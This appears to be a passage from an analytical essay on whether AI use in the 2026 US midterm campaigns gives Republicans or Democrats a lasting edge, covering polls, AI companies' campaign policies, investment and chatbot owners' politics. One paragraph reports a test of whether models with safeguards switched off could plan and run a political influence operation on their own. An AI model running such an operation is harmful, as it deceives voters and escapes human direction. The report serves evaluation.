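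Polls differ on which party benefits from AI as an issue. A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports a YouGov poll from the same month in which likely voters trusted Democrats more. A third poll, in four swing House districts, gave Democrats a lead of 7 to 10 points on holding AI executives accountable. The Democratic group Tomorrow Together commissioned that poll, then spent $4 million on ads in those districts attacking four Republicans for voting to block state AI regulation, according to *Democrats to weaponize AI in 4 swing House races* (Curi, 2026).

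These polls are about policy, and voters who want stricter rules for AI companies may not care how a campaign made its ads. Tomorrow Together could have run the same attack on a Republican who had never used AI. If the issue helped Democrats in 2026, it helped them against the whole Republican Party, so we can learn little from it about whether AI ads themselves lose votes.

### Can the other party copy it?

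Both parties can buy the same models for very little money. In the Post's analysis of campaign filings, the Republican National Committee was OpenAI's largest political customer, spending roughly $9,700 over the cycle. A Democratic congressional campaign in Washington state reported paying OpenAI $220.70, according to Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs*. By 2025 the progressive-aligned startups Chorus AI and BattlegroundAI were selling software that generates ads automatically, and the Republican firm Push Digital was doing much the same for its clients.

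AI companies restrict what campaigns may do with their models, but they apply the same rules to both parties. OpenAI has the strictest rules of the three companies in the table, set out in its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. Anthropic once banned almost all campaign content. It relaxed the ban in September 2025 (*Usage policy update*, 2025), and by April 2026 it counted creating campaign content as a legitimate request (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), which runs Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, does not mention election campaigns.

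| Company | What it forbids | What campaigns may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Campaign messages at scale, choosing which voters get which message, public campaign chatbots | Research, planning, data analysis, speeches that a person will deliver |
| Anthropic | Deceptive content, synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic, mass messages to voters that hide their artificial origin | Create campaign content |
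| SpaceXSI | Deceptively impersonating a real person or portraying someone in a false light | Anything else that is legal and within its general rules |

OpenAI does not always enforce its rules. When the Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, it wrote several, but a few weeks later it refused the same request. Two candidates stated in their official filings that they had used their subscriptions for advertising, which OpenAI forbids. A campaign that ignores the rules therefore has an edge over one that obeys them, but nobody has shown that one party ignores them more.

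A rule that applies to every campaign can still restrict one side more than the other. In November 2026, just after the midterms, Google clarified that advertisers may not use AI to impersonate public figures, even with a disclosure (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI*). If Google applies this to fake footage of opponents, it will restrict Republicans more than Democrats, because Republicans ran more of it.

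Campaigns can also avoid AI companies' rules by running a model themselves. Sanders and Schneier point out that free models are widely available. This makes it hard for a company to keep a capability from one party, or for one party to keep it from the other.

The main obstacle for Democrats is political. Weigel notes that a candidate who has criticized AI's threat to jobs risks looking like a hypocrite for using AI even to clean up a photo. That risk is growing. Mills and Curi describe research showing that mentions of technology on X by 21 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. If Democrats run against AI in 2028, they will find it harder to catch up, even though the tools are cheap.

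Adlai Stevenson's objections to television spots in 1952 held his party back for only one presidential election. Democrats may accept AI ads as quickly, and some already have. Governor Gavin Newsom of California uses AI images to parody Trump. An outside group that supported Colin Allred in a Texas House primary used AI images showing his opponent, Julie Johnson, with Trump. The Post reports that consultants expected more campaigns to leave AI ads to outside groups, as they do with negative ads. That would let Democratic candidates benefit from AI while criticizing it.

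### What could survive copying?

#### Records of conversations with voters

The text bots that Javaid describes also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use these records to shape later messages. The records are the most plausible example of an asset that campaigns could build up over time.

So far the records are small. Vector Political had held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations by July. Even if all of them had been in one state with 5 million voters, they would have covered at most 0.6% of those voters. A competitor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, but had reached only about half that. The records would also have to last beyond the campaigns that collected them, and a voter who worried about gas prices in 2026 may worry about something else by 2030.

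#### Trained staff

Both parties are training people to use AI. Wilson teaches Republican strategists and candidates. In 2025 the National Democratic Training Committee released a free AI course for Democratic campaigns, with help from an offshoot of Higher Ground Labs. Hoover, who writes to supporters for Higher Ground Labs, described the course as a way for Democrats to stay competitive. Free courses spread basic skills quickly, so neither party is likely to keep a large lead in them.

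#### Investment

Investment in campaign technology favors the Democrats by a wide margin. Higher Ground Labs says it has put more than $53 million into over 70 startups since 2017, an average of about $750,000 each. Sanders and Schneier found only one announced investment since 2022 by its Republican-aligned counterpart, Startup Caucus, for $50,000.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because it covers one fund on each side. Republicans have tended to rely on competing for-profit firms, whose spending on AI doesn't appear in any fund's announcements. The Democratic total also covers all kinds of campaign technology over about eight years. Still, if lasting advantages come from things that take years to build, the investment gap suggests an advantage for the Democrats, contrary to the prediction for 2026, which favoured the Republicans.

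However, Democrats ran only about one in eight of the identified AI ads, despite having the larger fund, their own startups and AI ad software. Kreiss's account of data analytics suggests that a party has to want to use a technology as well as invest in it.

### Owners with political ties

Some of the reasons Sanders and Schneier gave for expecting a Republican advantage concern control of a communication channel and have little to do with adopting it early. They wrote that Musk had shaped Grok to reflect his own ideology, that the Trump administration was using federal purchasing to influence the values built into AI models, and that large technology companies were moving closer to the Republican Party.

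Chatbots may well become an important campaign channel. *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (WTOP, 2026) reports that chatbots are "surprisingly willing" to recommend and rank candidates, and that campaigns are starting to rewrite their websites so that chatbots pick up their positions. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that, as of June, Grok's developer had no clear election policies and Grok would endorse candidates. But a chatbot that endorses candidates isn't necessarily biased towards one party.

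There are two reasons to doubt that chatbot owners will give one party a large or permanent advantage. Voters can choose among several chatbots, whereas Germans in 1933 had no alternative to state-controlled radio. Secret persuasion by a chatbot also had very little effect in the eight-week field experiment.

The owners also disagree with each other, and their loyalties change. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a group that backs candidates friendly to the industry, according to Good Morning America. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company itself has given nothing to candidates or super PACs. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, for use only on public education, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The two groups spent against each other in a Democratic primary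 in Manhattan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave six-figure sums to support Joe Biden in 2020, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. If the industry moved towards the Republicans mainly to win favour with a Republican White House, as Sanders and Schneier suspected, it may move again when the presidency changes party.

Musk is the strongest example of a partisan owner, since he controls both X and Grok and was the biggest donor in the midterms. He gave more than $400 million, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). That was more than twice what all sponsors spent on identified AI ads. His support also had a drawback, because Democrats used his name in attacks on the candidates he helped. Any effect of his money has to be separated from the effect of AI.

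### Is the gain large enough to matter?

The controlled experiments imply a gain that is tiny compared with a national swing like the one in 2026. It could still decide a close Senate race when the parties are evenly matched, so the prediction that AI will give one side a systematic advantage is most plausible for close races in ordinary years.

### Does AI improve too fast for historical comparisons?

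The best objection to judging AI by radio, television and direct mail is that AI is improving faster than they did. When a technology changes every few months, a campaign that is slightly behind its opponent could be using far worse tools.

AI models can gain new abilities quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a political influence operation without human prompting. With the safeguards switched off, only the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. A legitimate campaign would not want to run such an operation, but it could use a model's ability to carry out a long series of tasks.

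The argument can be put as a formula. If a tool doubles in quality every *D* months and the rival is using a version that is *L* months old, then:

Quality of the first mover's tool compared with the rival's = 2^(L/D)

The table uses a lag of eight months, the rough distance between Republican and Democratic consultants in daily AI use.

| How fast the tool improves | First mover's tool compared with the rival's |
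|---|---|
| Doubles every ten years | 1.05 times as good |
| Doubles every year | 1.6 times as good |
| Doubles every six months | 2.5 times as good |

A delay of the same length sets a rival back much further when the technology improves quickly. This matters in a single election because candidates can't postpone election day until they have caught up.

But the formula assumes the rival is stuck with an old version. A Democratic campaign that subscribes today gets the current model, not the one Republicans were using eight months ago, so its tool is immediately as good as theirs. It lacks experience, but experience loses value quickly when the tools keep changing.

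Hoover reported that Higher Ground Labs made fewer new investments in 2025 than ever before because the market was shifting and users were unsure what they needed. Higher Ground Labs now plans to back a smaller number of targeted tools instead of large groups of startups. Company rules can also make early work useless, since a campaign that built its outreach around ChatGPT could lose access whenever OpenAI decided to enforce its policy.

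A better AI model doesn't win proportionally more votes, since few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot however good it is. Fast improvement in AI makes an advantage in one election more likely to be large, but it makes a lasting advantage from the tool itself less likely. Past technologies are a reasonable guide to whether an AI lead will last, but not to how much it could matter in the first election.

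### What would prove each side wrong

An experiment could refute Sanders and Schneier's argument, though the Republican defeat in 2026 does not. A party could randomly assign some media markets to AI-generated ads and others to ordinary ads on the same budget. If the AI ads won no more votes, even counting the savings on production, then heavier use would not have given Republicans an advantage in persuasion. Fundraising and internal work would need separate tests.

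Whether a Republican edge in AI ads lasts two election cycles can't be tested until November 2030 at the earliest. Skeptics who expect any AI advantage to fade as radio's did would be wrong if Republicans were still winning votes or finding new donors more cheaply by then, after allowing for differences in money. They would also be wrong if records of conversations from 2026 predicted voters' behavior in 2030 much better than public voter files do. If the two parties' costs were about the same, the idea of a lasting edge would have failed.

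Democrats might also refuse to use AI ads throughout that period. Republicans would then have a long lead in adoption, and possibly a long advantage from it, but nobody could tell whether the advantage would have lasted if Democrats had used AI ads too.

The prediction of a backlash is easier to test. Researchers could show the same AI-generated ad to two random groups and tell only one that AI had made it. If the informed group supported the sponsor just as much, the Democrats who expect AI ads to backfire would be wrong about the ads, even if AI remained a good issue for them. If knowing that AI made the ad reduced support for the sponsor by more than the ad had raised it, Republican confidence would be misplaced, at least where the law requires a label.

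Claims about biased owners need a different test. Researchers could ask each chatbot the same questions about closely matched Republican and Democratic candidates, and repeat the test whenever a company changed its model, its rules or its owner. A consistent tilt towards one party would be evidence that the owner's control matters. Researchers would still need a field experiment to find out whether the tilt changed any votes.
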